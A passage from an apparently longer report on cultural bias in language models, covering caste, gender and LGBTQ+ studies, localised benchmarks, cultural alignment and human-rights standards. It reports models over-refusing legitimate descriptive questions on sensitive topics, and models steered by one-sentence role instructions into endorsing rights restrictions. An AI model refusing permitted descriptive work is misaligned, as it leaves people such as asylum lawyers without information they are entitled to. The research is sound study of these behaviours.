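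These findings may be compatible. A model can associate Dalits with dirty work and still score a detailed résumé on its merits, as a human recruiter sometimes does. Surnames may also be a weak signal in many parts of India, or one that developers have already trained their models to ignore, as the example of Mohammed suggests. In that case, finding no surname bias would be weak evidence of how a model treats an applicant whose village or father's occupation reveals their caste.

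Other differences may produce larger gaps than caste does. In *RupeeBias*, Nair, Talaviya and colleagues (2026) asked nine models for advice on salaries, pay rises, counter-offers and freelance prices in India's technology sector. Their 39,150 prompts described otherwise identical people, each with one of 87 identities. The figures for two such people differed by 20.2% on average, roughly the difference between salaries of 900,000 and 1,100,000 rupees a year. For most models the biggest gaps were between urban and rural people, often followed by gaps between people with different disabilities, so a test that covered only caste would miss both.

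Sarvam 105B, which an Indian company developed, had the largest average gap, at 37.9%, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash had the smallest, at 8.1%, so a locally developed model is not necessarily fairer to local people. Nair and colleagues also measured how consistently each model ranked the groups, on a scale where 1 means the same order every time, and no model averaged above 0.35. Part of the 20.2% therefore comes from erratic advice rather than steady prejudice. Erratic advice is just as bad for a worker who asks for too little because of it, but an auditor would look for a different remedy.

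### Rebuilding a benchmark for another society

The easiest way to test a model in another language is to translate an American benchmark. Kumar (2026), in *Lost in Translation: Why Lower Bias Scores Don't Mean Fairer Models*, did this with 362 items, ten models and seven languages. A score of 0.5 meant that a model found the stereotyped and counter-stereotyped versions of a sentence equally likely. The average score was highest in English, at 0.536, and lowest in Hindi, at 0.506. Every model scored lower in every other language than in English, but these lower scores don't necessarily mean that the models are less biased in those languages.

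Kumar shows that a model can average close to 0.5 however strongly it leans on individual items, if it leans towards the stereotype on half of them and against it on the other half. Scores on individual items were as far from 0.5 in other languages as in English, but they were largely different scores. An item's English score had a correlation of only 0.23 with its translated score, compared with 0.48 when Kumar merely reworded the English. In Hindi and Spanish, rewording an item within the language hardly changed its score, so the new pattern was not random there. The models may have learned other associations from Hindi text that the American items were not written to detect.

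Kumar discarded 37 items because translation had made the two versions of each identical, mostly in languages whose pronouns do not distinguish "he" from "she".

Other researchers rebuild the test. KoBBQ is a Korean version of BBQ. Many of the American items did not work in Korean as written, so KoBBQ keeps some after translation, replaces the group in others, drops those that make no sense in Korea and adds new ones about Korean prejudices. An Indian team could adapt BBQ in the same way. The story about the girl and the boy in the maths lesson might need only new names. A story about an American ethnic minority might still work with a Dalit as its subject, but the team would have to check that Indians hold the same stereotype about Dalits. The team would also have to write new stories about caste and marriage.

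Rebuilding a test for each country means that a Korean score and an American score come from different questions, so nobody can say which model or country did better. The SHADES dataset instead presents the same stereotypes in 16 languages, so a tester can compare results and see whether a stereotype from one society turns up in a model's answers in another's language. But a shared list will probably contain fewer of the prejudices that matter in a single town than a local test would.

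A national test may also be too broad. *AmchiBias* (2026) measures stereotypes about groups in Goa, a state on India's west coast, in English and in Konkani, the local language. In English, all five models leaned towards caste stereotypes, with scores from 53.5% to 67.3%. In Konkani, three of them scored between 43.6% and 51.5%. This may be because Goans have their own caste terms, such as *Bamon* for Brahmin, which rarely appeared in the models' training data. If so, these models scored low because they didn't recognise the groups, and their scores could rise with more training in Konkani.

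A fairness test may need a new list of harms as well as a new list of groups. Qadri, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *AI's Regimes of Representation*, showed AI-generated images to 36 people from Pakistan, India and Bangladesh and asked what the models had got right and wrong. The participants complained that the models failed to draw well-known figures and buildings, fell back on the region's dominant cultures, and repeated old clichés about South Asia. A test that counted men and women in the pictures would have missed all of these problems. Qadri and colleagues note that such failures may not be unique to South Asia. They did not recruit participants by caste or class, so the discussions may have missed harms that poorer South Asians would have raised.

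A well-intended test can reward a harm. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *How AI Models Reproduce Caste Bias* (2026) describes asking Google's Gemini to polish an email that began "My name is Rohan Kamble, a Dalit researcher". Gemini deleted "Dalit". A tester who wants outputs free of group labels might count that as an improvement, but many Dalits choose the word as a political identity. An MIT Technology Review investigation, which The Living Library excerpts, reports that ChatGPT changed a Dalit applicant's surname to Sharma, a high-caste name. These are individual examples, and the Center, which campaigns on the issue, gives no sample sizes.

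### Who writes the tests

*Whose fairness?* (Shrestha, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) analysed 692 papers on AI bias published between 2015 and early 2026. First authors in the United States wrote 48.7% of them, and 58.3% of those in general fairness research, which supplies many of the definitions and benchmarks that researchers in medicine and other fields use. Among countries in the underrepresented regions, India had the most papers by first authors, with 20, or about 3% of the total. The median paper had 9 citations but the mean was 93.5, because a few papers received most of the citations.

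An author's country is only a rough guide to a paper's subject or viewpoint. The best-known study of fairness in India came from Google Research in California, and three of its five authors were Indian. The subjects of the papers are a more direct measure, and Sambasivan and colleagues found an even stronger imbalance there. Of 138 papers at the field's leading conference in 2019 and 2020, only a handful mentioned a non-Western country, and one examined a non-Western setting in any depth.

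In *How Fair is Software Fairness Testing?*, Barcomb, Licorish and colleagues (2026) argue that fairness testing works largely as "a mechanism for legitimizing culturally specific values as universal standards". They say testers use Western demographic categories, define harm by Western ethics, and often treat the majority group's results as the norm that other groups fall short of. When a system passes, they argue, its makers present agreement with Western ideals as progress for everybody.

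Barcomb and colleagues' position paper presents no new data and treats two claims as one. The first is that the categories, stories and datasets are Western, which the caste tests and the 692 papers support well. The second is that the values behind them are also Western, so a test for equal treatment imposes foreign values. Barcomb and colleagues give less evidence for this claim, and the evidence for the first does not support it. American testers may have left out caste because they knew little about it, not because their values permit caste discrimination.

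### Whether a norm's origin counts against it

Even if the norm of equal treatment spread from the West, that would not make it invalid elsewhere. Decimal numerals came from India, and they are just as reliable in other countries. Rejecting a claim only because of where it came from is usually called the genetic fallacy.

The argument from origin would also give strange results in India. Caste hierarchy is South Asian, so if local origin counted in a norm's favour, the hierarchy would have a better claim there than an imported ban on discrimination. But opposition to caste is South Asian too, so origin cannot settle the dispute. B. R. Ambedkar, who supplied most of the ideas behind today's Dalit politics, built a movement on an idea of social justice that Sambasivan and colleagues distinguish from the American philosopher John Rawls's theory.

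A relativist may object that calling this a fallacy begs the question. Someone who thinks a norm binds only the society that accepts it has a fair reason to ask which society it belongs to. But that depends on who accepts the norm now, not on where it originated. India's constitution prohibits the state from discriminating by caste. Even if its drafters had copied that article from abroad, it would by now be an Indian norm on most relativist accounts.

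A test's origin can still be evidence of a fault. People tend to overlook harms that are rare in the country where they work, which is a good reason to check their tests before using them elsewhere. A shared origin also makes agreement weaker evidence. If fifty papers take their categories from BBQ, and BBQ took most of its categories from an American legal list, the fifty papers are closer to one opinion than to fifty. But the auditor still has to find the actual fault. Sambasivan and colleagues mention the Fitzpatrick scale, which fairness researchers use to classify skin tone, though its inventor designed it to measure sensitivity to ultraviolet light. That history is a reason for suspicion, but the objection to using the scale in India is that nobody had calibrated it on the range of Indian skin tones.

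People may also resent a foreign test because they had no say in it, but that objection, like much of Goffi's, is about who writes the rules, not whether the rules are valid.

### One principle applied to new facts

Adding caste to a test does not require a new principle. Many people in many countries accept that inherited status should not bar anyone from opportunity. An auditor applying this principle would examine race, among other things, in the United States and caste in India. In Chile, an auditor might examine surnames. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) describes records of more than four million Santiago residents, in which high-status surnames formed a distinct cluster tied to elite neighbourhoods. Auditors in the three countries would collect different data but could share a moral outlook.

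Facts about which groups face harm in one country can also apply in others. People take caste with them when they emigrate, so an auditor in California may also need to test for caste bias. APrIGF's *Contextualising Fairness* (2024), the outline of a tutorial on AI governance in Asia, suggested that caste may not be relevant in the United States or Europe. But one of Sambasivan and colleagues' interviewees said that white technology workers do not understand caste well enough to notice the harm.

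The two managers who disagreed about night work suggested a rough check, which was whether a disagreement would survive a change in the facts. An American auditor who left caste out through ignorance will presumably add it after learning how caste works. A local manager who thinks Dalits unfit to handle goods already knows this, and will object to the test because of what it measures. So localising a test is different from deferring to local custom. The auditor uses local knowledge to find a form of discrimination that some local people approve of, whereas deferring to that custom would mean leaving caste out.

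Relativists can reply that this principle, like Hart's precept about like cases, settles little until someone decides which inherited statuses count. Citizenship is an inherited status for most people, and wealth often is too, yet few auditors would call an employer biased for asking about work permits. The principle leaves such cases open, but it clearly rules out caste discrimination, which excludes people from ordinary jobs because of the family they were born into.

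Reservations fit the single-principle reading less well. Indians and Americans both use the language of equal opportunity, but India permits large quotas and the US Supreme Court has banned various kinds. The difference partly reflects circumstances, such as how long the exclusion lasted and how many people it affected. It also seems to reflect a disagreement about how much repairing past wrongs should weigh against treating today's applicants equally, which more facts might not settle. American governments also once used quotas, for black workers under the New Deal. As with the fairness measures in the four-country survey, the two societies seem to recognise the same considerations but rank them differently.

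Barcomb and colleagues describe a sharper conflict, in which a fairness test may require full transparency while a community regards some of its knowledge as its own and not for outsiders. If a people keeps certain ceremonies secret, a tester who counts missing cultural knowledge as a harm, as Qadri and colleagues' participants did, will mark down a model that can't describe them. The community would think this gap proper and would consider itself harmed by a model that filled it.

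A universalist can answer that the shared principle is consent, which hospitals already apply to medical records. Consent covers much of the case, but a medical record concerns one patient, who is free to publish it. If the ceremonies belong to the people as a whole, an individual member has no right to describe them online. An auditor who believes that individuals may tell their own stories disagrees with the community about who can give consent, even when they agree on every fact. Barcomb and colleagues also want communities to be able to refuse all algorithmic decisions about them. A test that measures how fairly a tool ranks people cannot record this kind of objection.

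In *Sima AIunty*, Naik, Kar and colleagues (2026) asked five families of models to judge matches from the standpoint of a bride or groom of a given caste, using real profiles from an Indian matrimonial site with the caste and income changed. The models rated matches within a caste up to about 30% higher than matches between castes. Ratings fell as the distance between the two castes in the hierarchy grew, and Dalits received an additional penalty.

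Naik and colleagues treat this as caste bias, but a low rating could be an accurate forecast of how families will react. The models were rating social acceptance and marital stability, among other things. In a 2012 survey, only about 5% of Indian marriages were between castes, and some couples who marry across caste face violence from their relatives. The principle about opportunity also may not apply, since many people who would never let an employer choose by caste think that individuals may choose a spouse for any reason they like. The auditor has a stronger case against the matchmaking service than against the bride. If families consult a model before they decide, its forecast of their prejudice may help cause the rejection it predicts.

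## What happens when language models follow local norms

Developers sometimes build local norms into a model on purpose. Cultural alignment means either how closely a model's answers match the values or norms that people in a given population report, or the effort to make them match more closely. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, treat a population's values as a spread of opinions, not a single view. Some Danes oppose abortion, for example, but the subject divides Danes much less than it divides Americans. A model aligned with Denmark would therefore give answers opposing abortion about as often as Danes do in a survey.

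A company may want its model to follow local norms only because customers like it. But developers who treat a population's answers as the correct ones for users who live there are practicing something close to localism, and experiments can show what happens when they do.

### Gender stereotypes in four languages

*Anchoring LLM Gender Bias to Human Baselines* (Choi, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) asked six models to play a hiring manager who had just hired "Candidate A" and rate the candidate on a 100-item personality questionnaire. The only other information was the candidate's sex. Each model rated 400 men and 400 women in each of four languages.

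The researchers focused on emotionality, a trait that covers fearfulness, anxiety, dependence and sentimentality. They subtracted the men's average rating from the women's and divided the result by the average standard deviation of the two groups to get a measure called Cohen's d. A d of 0 means the model rated men and women alike, and a higher d means it rated women as more emotional. For comparison, they used the same measure from earlier surveys in which people rated themselves.

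| | English | Korean | Japanese | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People rating themselves | 0.98 (United States) | 0.41 (South Korea) | 0.47 (Japan) | 0.65 (Hong Kong) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.49 | 2.04 | 1.72 | 1.52 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.76 | 0.93 | 1.47 | 1.35 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| DeepSeek | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.11 |
| Syn-Pro | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.32 |
| HyperCLOVA X | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.18 |

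When prompted in Japanese, both Syn-Pro, which a Korean and a Japanese company built for Japan, and the Chinese model DeepSeek came close to the Japanese figure. But when prompted in Chinese, DeepSeek showed almost no difference between the sexes, far below the figure for Hong Kong, which stood in for mainland China. Claude, prompted in Korean, overstated the difference, making it five times as large as in Koreans' self-ratings. Syn-Pro's match was partly luck, because it exaggerated how much more sentimental women are than men and understated how much more fearful they are, and the two errors roughly cancelled out.

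The comparison is rough because the people described themselves and the models described strangers. Cohen's d also depends on how much the ratings vary. If a model's average ratings of women and men differ by 0.2 points and its ratings have a standard deviation of 0.1, d is 2. If people's average ratings differ by the same amount but have a standard deviation of 0.5, d is 0.4. Choi and colleagues found the same general pattern with other formulas, but their results don't show that Claude's stereotype was five times as strong as a Korean manager's, partly because nobody asked Korean managers for their ratings.

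Choi and colleagues want auditors to compare models with local baselines instead of universal ideals, but they decline to rank the results because the ideal depends on which norm is adopted. The surveys found larger differences between the sexes in countries with more gender equality, so a hiring assistant that matched the local baseline would describe women as much more emotional than men in the United States but only slightly more emotional in South Korea, without exaggerating either difference. An auditor who thinks employers should infer nothing about a new recruit from sex alone would want a d of 0 in every language. By that standard, Syn-Pro's Japanese result is a failure and the best figure in the table is HyperCLOVA X's 0.06 in English.

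A model can also match a country in one task and not in another. In *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male*, Kazemi, Popli and colleagues (2026) surveyed 695 people in India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States about who most often did each of 22 jobs and household tasks in their country. They asked eight models the same questions, then used prompts that didn't mention gender to have the models write videos, podcasts and films about a person doing each job or task.

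When asked directly, five general-purpose models followed the national patterns well, with an average correlation of 0.81 with the people surveyed, even though the patterns differ between countries. For example, Americans strongly associated secretaries with women, while Indians associated them with men. The same models produced many more men when they wrote scripts. By the researchers' approximate conversion, the direct answers were 44% male on average and the scripts 66%, compared with about 75% in studies of real film and television. Cooks were 16% male in the direct answers and 79% male in the scripts.

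Outside the United States, this shift was small when the prompts were in English. It was four to six times larger in Hindi and Yoruba and about twice as large in Swahili, but no larger in Hausa. An auditor working only in English would have missed most of it. One model, UlizaLlama3, leaned towards women instead, probably because its developers had trained it on Swahili conversations that came mostly from pregnant women and new mothers rather than from the local population as a whole.

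Instructions did not fix the problem. When Kazemi and colleagues asked for balanced genders, or told the models not to default to a male protagonist, most models produced too many women compared with the survey. GPT-5.1's correlation with the survey fell from 0.45 to −0.22 with the first instruction and to −0.09 with the second. Telling the models to match the country's real demographics did not reliably improve the results.

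### Why an accurate match can be the wrong target

Kazemi and colleagues end up asking, "what is the right target?" A model that matches the survey will repeat the population's current patterns, including those the population is trying to change. But if developers make the model always write equal numbers of men and women, they impose their own values on people who may not share them.

The answer depends partly on what the model is doing. Suppose nine out of ten night-shift packers in the warehouse town are men. A chatbot that gives a journalist this figure is describing the town correctly. If it writes a training video for new packers, a realistic cast of nine men and one woman is a reasonable starting point, but the company may want to show more women so that more apply. If it ranks applicants, the figure is irrelevant and using it would discriminate against women, because the number of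 men who already pack boxes is no evidence that a particular woman would pack them badly.

A relativist may object that this separates description from standards too sharply, because if local standards determine what is fair, an accurate description of those standards is also a description of what is fair there. That could be right, but only for data that record standards. Choi and colleagues' baselines instead record how people see their own personalities. Kazemi and colleagues asked who most often does a job, and deliberately did not ask who should. An Indian respondent who reports that men do most of the engineering may also think that engineering firms should hire more women. Surveys of moral opinion come closer to what a relativist needs, but they record what individuals think, and the relativist still has to explain why the most common opinion should bind people who disagree.

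Developers sometimes turn a description of local norms into a standard without noticing. Prabhune, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2025), in *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization*, suggest that a system might recommend different jobs in regions where cultural norms limit which roles are acceptable, though scientific facts and financial disclosures must be the same for everyone. They would accept cultural adaptation when users ask for it. This condition matters because a woman who asks for jobs her parents would approve of has chosen the filter herself. If the system instead works out where she lives and drops night work from the list, it applies her neighbours' opinions without her asking, and she may never find out about those jobs.

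### Two chatbots in February 2024

In an early experiment, *Exploring LGBTQ+ Bias in Generative AI Answers*, Vicsek, Vancsó and colleagues (2024) tested two chatbots, both since retired, with eight hostile moral opinions about gay people, such as "I am of the view that being gay is wrong". Others said that being gay was abnormal, immoral, sinful or unjustifiable, or that gay people should not marry, adopt children or have equal rights. Each statement came in five versions. One gave no information about the user, and the others began with "I live in Russia", "I live in Saudi Arabia", "I am an Orthodox Christian" or "I am a Conservative Muslim".

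On 3 February 2024, the researchers entered each of the 40 prompts ten times into OpenAI's ChatGPT 3.5 and ten times into Google's Bard, for a total of 800 replies. They classified the text and counted the words in each category. Explicit support was text in which the chatbot itself defended gay people or stated a supportive view as fact. Rights-based support was explicit support that appealed to human rights, dignity or the harm of discrimination. Relativist text attributed differences of opinion to culture or religion and urged respect for those differences.

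| Information about the user | Bard: explicit support | Bard: rights-based support | ChatGPT: explicit support | ChatGPT: relativist text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 20% | 14% | 13% |
| Lives in Russia | 54% | 24% | 11% | 17% |
| Lives in Saudi Arabia | 53% | 24% | 9% | 18% |
| Orthodox Christian | 28% | 6% | 8% | 11% |
| Conservative Muslim | 28% | 5% | 8% | 24% |

Bard's explicit support hardly changed when the user named a country but fell by about half when the user named a religion. ChatGPT's support fell in all four cases, to an average of 9%. Neither chatbot became openly hostile, and text endorsing anti-gay opinions, or the user's right to hold them, stayed below 2% throughout. Neutral remarks, such as explanations of why believers might hold the view, replaced most of the lost support.

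Percentages of text can mislead because Bard wrote longer replies when it had information about the user. With no information, it wrote about 5,700 words of explicit support across 80 replies. That total rose to about 9,700 for users in Russia but fell to about 3,800 for Conservative Muslims, so their lower percentage did reflect less support.

Vicsek and colleagues suggest that writers often discuss countries in terms of their laws and human rights records but discuss religions in terms of values that deserve respect. The chatbots may have learned this pattern from such writing, or the companies may have trained them to be careful about faith. The experiment could not distinguish between these explanations. ChatGPT's advice to respect diverse opinions also seems to have been partly formulaic, since it gave the same advice in response to statements in favour of gay rights.

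A less supportive reply is not always worse for gay people, because a believer may find an argument from within the faith more persuasive than a paragraph about international law. Velleman similarly recommends looking for reasons inside a community's own way of life. ChatGPT's replies to Orthodox Christians contained less relativist text because they emphasized disagreement among Orthodox Christians. Bard's replies to religious users often described faith as an individual matter. The study measured how much support the replies contained but did not test whether they changed anyone's mind.

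Vicsek and colleagues also quote a January 2024 interview in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, discussed adapting ChatGPT to countries and users. Altman ruled out following a country that wanted gay people killed, but thought the model should be able to express some views about gay people that he personally disagreed with. He was proposing that models follow local norms within a universal limit. The effect of this proposal depends largely on where the limit lies, and his only example of a norm beyond it was an extreme one.

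### What newer models do

Newer models still change their answers depending on the user's language and the role they are given, but they differ widely from one another. In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026) wrote 144 English scenarios in which a government restricts a right and translated them into seven other languages, making 1,152 in all. Another model scored the replies of eleven models from 1 (strongly rejects the restriction) to 5 (strongly endorses it).

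Most of the models endorsed restrictions more readily in Chinese and Hindi than in English. GPT-3.5, the oldest model, scored 2.82 in Spanish and 4.6 in Hindi. Samway and colleagues did not ask Chinese or Hindi speakers about the scenarios, so these results don't show that the models were adopting Chinese and Indian norms. The models may have had less safety training in those languages, or the machine translation may have softened the restrictions. A change of language can therefore change the values a model expresses without matching them to those of any particular group.

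Instructions had a larger effect. The researchers told each model to act as a staunch defender either of individual rights or of government authority. In English, scores for the two roles differed by an average of 3.1 points out of a possible 4. Gemma 3 27B scored 2.27 with no instruction and almost 5 as a defender of government authority. Claude Sonnet 4 stayed at 2.4 even in that role, although it was easier to sway in other languages than in English. A government could therefore make most of these models more compliant with a one-sentence instruction, without retraining them.

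Naming a country in the prompt is less dependable. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) measured the distance between models' survey answers and those of six countries. A prompt naming Japan cut DeepSeek V3.1's distance from Japan from 252 to 98. The same prompt moved GPT-5 away from the United States (from 87 to 318) but barely closer to Japan (from 255 to 253). A prompt naming Iran moved GPT-5 much closer to China and no closer to Iran. Even with a prompt naming China, DeepSeek, a Chinese model, was further from China than from any of the other five countries.

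Models from 2026 also have the opposite fault. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) finds that GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro make societies look more alike than they are. In 16 societies, prompting in the local language instead of English removed 69% of the shortfall in variation for Claude, 53% for GPT-5.4 and 22% for Gemini. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) finds that models match public opinion well in only a few countries, but that the language of the prompt can steer them towards a particular country's opinions.

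Two models can also handle the same cue in opposite ways. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) describes asking two models, each with a Hindu persona, whether they would say that same-gender attraction is natural and acceptable. One dropped the persona and said yes, citing science and widely accepted ethical views. The other stayed in the role and replied that the Hindu scriptures known as the Vedas and Puranas describe many forms of love, and that what matters is dharma, or righteous conduct. This is only one example, but the second model's answer drew on the local tradition without being hostile to same-gender attraction. A tradition usually contains support for more than one answer, so a developer who asks for "the Hindu view" leaves the choice of answer to the model.

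### Matching the average and losing the minority

*Alignment by Stereotyping* (2026) points out that earlier tests of cultural alignment compared a model's average with a group's average. A model could pass by treating every member of the group as the same typical person.

*Aligned but Flattened* (Zhang, Xu and Zhang, 2026) shows something like this happening during training. The researchers trained six small models on answers from 14 countries in the World Values Survey, then asked the models to answer survey questions as particular people, such as a female teacher in China. Training improved the match with real respondents by between 1.7 and 11.9 points out of 100, but it also made the answers more uniform. Real respondents chose an average of 3.61 different options per question. The models averaged between 2.06 and 2.66 before training, and five of the six averaged fewer than 1.6 afterwards.

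When asked how much they trusted people of another nationality, 54% of respondents answered "somewhat". Nearly all the trained models answered "not very much" every time. The scoring gives partial credit for near misses, so a model can score fairly well with an answer that most people did not give. Match scores fell sharply for some personas. For one Nigerian persona, the score fell in every family of models, in one case from 51.5 to 37.6.

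Zhang and colleagues' main measure of diversity compares people from different countries, so it is only indirect evidence that training erases minorities within a country. However, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) did find large differences within countries when it looked at people's preferences between answers to everyday prompts. It used two scales that political scientists often use to compare cultures, but these did not explain differences between countries. In Europe, *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) found that people's country and their social characteristics explained similar amounts of the variation in how well models matched their values. It also raises the concern that models match people of higher social and economic status better. A developer who adjusted a model country by country could leave any such gap unchanged.

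One remedy is to align models with smaller groups. *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?* (2026) reports that fairly simple training on more than 20,000 examples improved how well models matched subgroups' values, including those of subgroups whose combinations of characteristics were missing from the training data. It warns that this could amplify existing biases unless developers attend to fairness. Smaller groups also have minorities. Some religious women over 60 in the warehouse town will think the applicant should take the job.

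Copying the whole spread of opinion does not solve this either. Suppose 70% of the town thinks it wrong for women to work nights. A researcher simulating a survey needs a model that gives that answer 70% of the time. But if the applicant asks the same model whether she would be doing wrong, she has a 70% chance of a discouraging answer and a 30% chance of an encouraging one. A reply that described both views and the reasons people give for each would help her more. So a model that matches the population perfectly, as a simulation ideally would, can still be a poor adviser to one of its members.

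### When safety training hides what people think

Refusing to repeat local opinions also has drawbacks. In *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs* (2025, revised 2026), Zahraei, Tur and colleagues tested 26 models on 864 survey questions from 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. Twenty-nine of the questions were about subjects that developers often train models to avoid, such as homosexuality, domestic violence and religious tolerance. Models that had completed the full training process refused to answer 24% of these, compared with 12% of harmless questions.

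When models refuse to answer a question, they could often have answered it well. Before a model writes a word, it assigns a probability to each possible one. Zahraei and colleagues looked at the probabilities that models gave to a survey's answer options when they refused, and compared them with what people in the country had said. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, these probabilities scored 0.718 on the sensitive questions, while the answers that models did give scored 0.690. The difference is small, and it did not hold on average across a wider set of 222 questions. But it suggests that models sometimes refuse when they could have described local opinion more accurately than they do in the answers they give.

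The loss was uneven. On the sensitive questions, answers about Palestinians were the most accurate, but models also refused to give them most often. Models readily answered another nine of the 29 questions, mostly about gender equality, but got them wrong, so removing refusals would not improve those answers.

These refusals treat a request for a description as a request for approval. A lawyer preparing an asylum claim for a gay client may need to know how many people in the client's country would reject a gay neighbour, and a refusal doesn't help. Zahraei and colleagues found that asking how an average person from a country would answer improved accuracy on sensitive questions 2.6 times as much as telling the model to imagine being that person. Asking about an average person makes it clear that the user wants a report. However, it also narrowed the range of answers, so although the models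 described the average better, they were worse at describing how much people disagreed.

Using the local language slightly lowered accuracy for nearly every model, including those that specialised in Arabic. Models gave identical answers for all 14 Arabic-speaking countries on 66.5% of questions in Arabic, compared with 46.5% in English, although the surveys show real differences between these countries. A Tunisian user might therefore avoid American defaults but still get generic Arab views instead of Tunisian ones.

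Some models can be safe without losing accuracy on sensitive questions. GPT-5 refused these questions hardly more often than harmless ones and answered them more accurately than any other model tested. A developer can therefore let a model report what people think about homosexuality or wife-beating while stopping it from recommending violence.

### Giving less weight to the sharpest disagreements

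Some engineers look for a compromise during training. Developers use a reward model to score possible replies, then train a chatbot to produce the highest-scoring ones. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) starts with a global reward model, trained on preferences from many people, and adapts it to one country at a time.

Raters from the country have compared pairs of replies. The method first discards most pairs on which they agree with the global model, because these reveal nothing distinctive about the country. It then gives each remaining pair a weight:

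W = min(e^((r₊ − r₋)/β), 1)

Here r₊ is the global model's score for the reply that the local raters preferred, r₋ is its score for the reply they rejected, and β controls how quickly the weight falls. With β = 1, a pair has a weight of 0.37 if the global model scores the rejected reply 1 point higher, and 0.05 if it scores that reply 3 points higher. Mild disagreements between the local raters and the global model therefore influence the new model far more than strong ones.

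The best version predicted local preferences correctly 63.4% of the time across seven countries, including Chile, Israel and South Africa. Ordinary training on all the local data reached 62.1%, and the global model reached 58.6%. The gain is modest, although the method also used less data.

The compromise resembles Wong's idea of many acceptable moralities within limits, but Wong derives the limits from what any morality is for, while here they come from the preferences of the global model's raters. Oh and colleagues do not assume the global model is correct, and they acknowledge that a large disagreement might reflect a real cultural preference or a careless rating. The formula cannot distinguish prejudice from a justified complaint. If few of the global raters knew anything about caste, an Indian rater's strong objection to a casteist joke could look like an outlier and receive almost no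 weight.

### Who speaks for a culture

All these methods need someone to say what the local norm is. The political philosopher Susan Moller Okin saw a danger in this. *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?*, Okin's 1997 essay, argues that defenders of group rights pay attention to differences between cultures but too little to differences of power within them, especially inside the home. The people who speak for a group are often its older men, and older women may help to enforce rules that once restricted them. Okin therefore wanted younger women in particular to take part in any negotiation over a group's rights. In the warehouse town, the manager and the applicant's mother could both truthfully describe the local custom, and the applicant would still disagree.

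The philosopher Uma Narayan, who grew up in India, faced the related charge that feminism is a Western import. In *Dislocating Cultures*, also from 1997, she replied that her feminism began with what she saw of her mother's life in an Indian household. She also noticed that people apply the label "Western" selectively. Leaders who welcome foreign technology may call changes in women's roles a betrayal of tradition. The warehouse manager would be doing the same if he ranked applicants with imported software and then rejected night work for women as a foreign idea.

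Relativists can accept much of this. Velleman allows that a practice may clash with other things a community values, and dissenters are often the first to point out the clash. But relativists lose the convenience of a single local norm that a developer can look up. If they treat the majority's view as the norm, they need an argument for majority rule in morals, and the dissenters have no obvious reason to accept it. Survey majorities are also suspect where the law punishes one of the answers. Vicsek and colleagues cite the anthropologist Lila Abu-Lughod on the habit of presenting cultures as unanimous, and add that this ignores how coercion and propaganda shape them.

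Automatic adaptation makes the problem worse. In Vicsek and colleagues' experiment, users stated their hostility to gay people as well as their country. But a company that adapted replies by location would give a gay man in Riyadh the same replies as the neighbour he fears. He might be the person who most needs a supportive answer, and he could not safely ask for one by changing his profile.

A serious reply to this objection is that powerful outsiders have often claimed to speak for a culture's women and minorities in order to dominate it. Abu-Lughod made this case in a 2002 article, *Do Muslim Women Really Need Saving?*, after American officials had presented the war in Afghanistan partly as a liberation of Afghan women. She compared this with colonial Egypt, where the British administrator Lord Cromer condemned the veil as oppressive while opposing votes for women in Britain. She argued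 that would-be rescuers tend to assume they know what the women want, and to blame culture for suffering that also comes from war and poverty, which the rescuers' own governments may have helped cause.

A foreign AI company could behave similarly. It might cite the women in the warehouse town as its reason for overriding local norms, without having asked any of them, when its main interest was selling the same model everywhere. That would be a good reason to distrust the company, but it would not show that no women object to the custom or that those who do are wrong. Abu-Lughod did not defend relativism, and her criticism of treating cultures as unanimous applies to localists as much as to rescuers.

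In *Decolonizing Universalism*, the philosopher Serene Khader argues that people can oppose sexist oppression everywhere without believing that Western ways of life are the cure for it. Someone can hold that a practice wrongs women and still be badly mistaken about what would help them. For example, advice to put independence first may do more harm than good to women who depend on relatives for housing and childcare.

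On this view, a chatbot could tell the applicant plainly that the employer has no good reason to reject her, without urging her to defy her family. Its advice would have to take into account whether her parents might throw her out, whether other women at the warehouse share lifts home, and whether she wants a confrontation. Neither a survey of the town's opinions nor a rule the company wrote abroad contains this information.

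## Human rights as a common standard

If neither the software firm's rules nor a survey of the town can settle what the warehouse owes the applicant, an auditor might look for a standard that both countries have already accepted. Human rights are the leading candidate for a minimal standard, which is a requirement that applies everywhere, even if cultures differ in other ways.

The United Nations General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948, by 48 votes to none with eight abstentions. Article 2 entitles everyone to the same rights "without distinction of any kind", including race, sex, religion, social origin and birth. The 1979 UN convention on discrimination against women is closer to the warehouse case. Its Article 11 requires states to ensure "the application of the same criteria for selection in matters of employment". The convention has 189 parties, not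 including the United States. When India joined, it declared that it would not interfere in the personal affairs of any community without that community's consent, but this declaration applied only to the articles on social customs and marriage. An auditor could therefore tell an Indian warehouse manager that India accepted Article 11 without that qualification.

### Relative universality

A signature on a treaty is not a moral argument. The American political scientist Jack Donnelly tried to say more exactly how human rights are universal, and called the result "relative universality". In *Neither Relative nor Universal* (2008), Goodhart sets out the six senses of "universal" that Donnelly distinguishes:

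| Sense | Claim | Donnelly's view |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | People have human rights simply because they are human | Part of the idea, but does not show that any such rights exist |
| Functional | Human rights are the best protection yet found against threats that now exist almost everywhere | True for people today |
| Legal | Nearly every state accepts the Universal Declaration | True, but states could change their minds |
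| Overlapping consensus | Followers of many moral and religious traditions accept human rights | Increasingly true |
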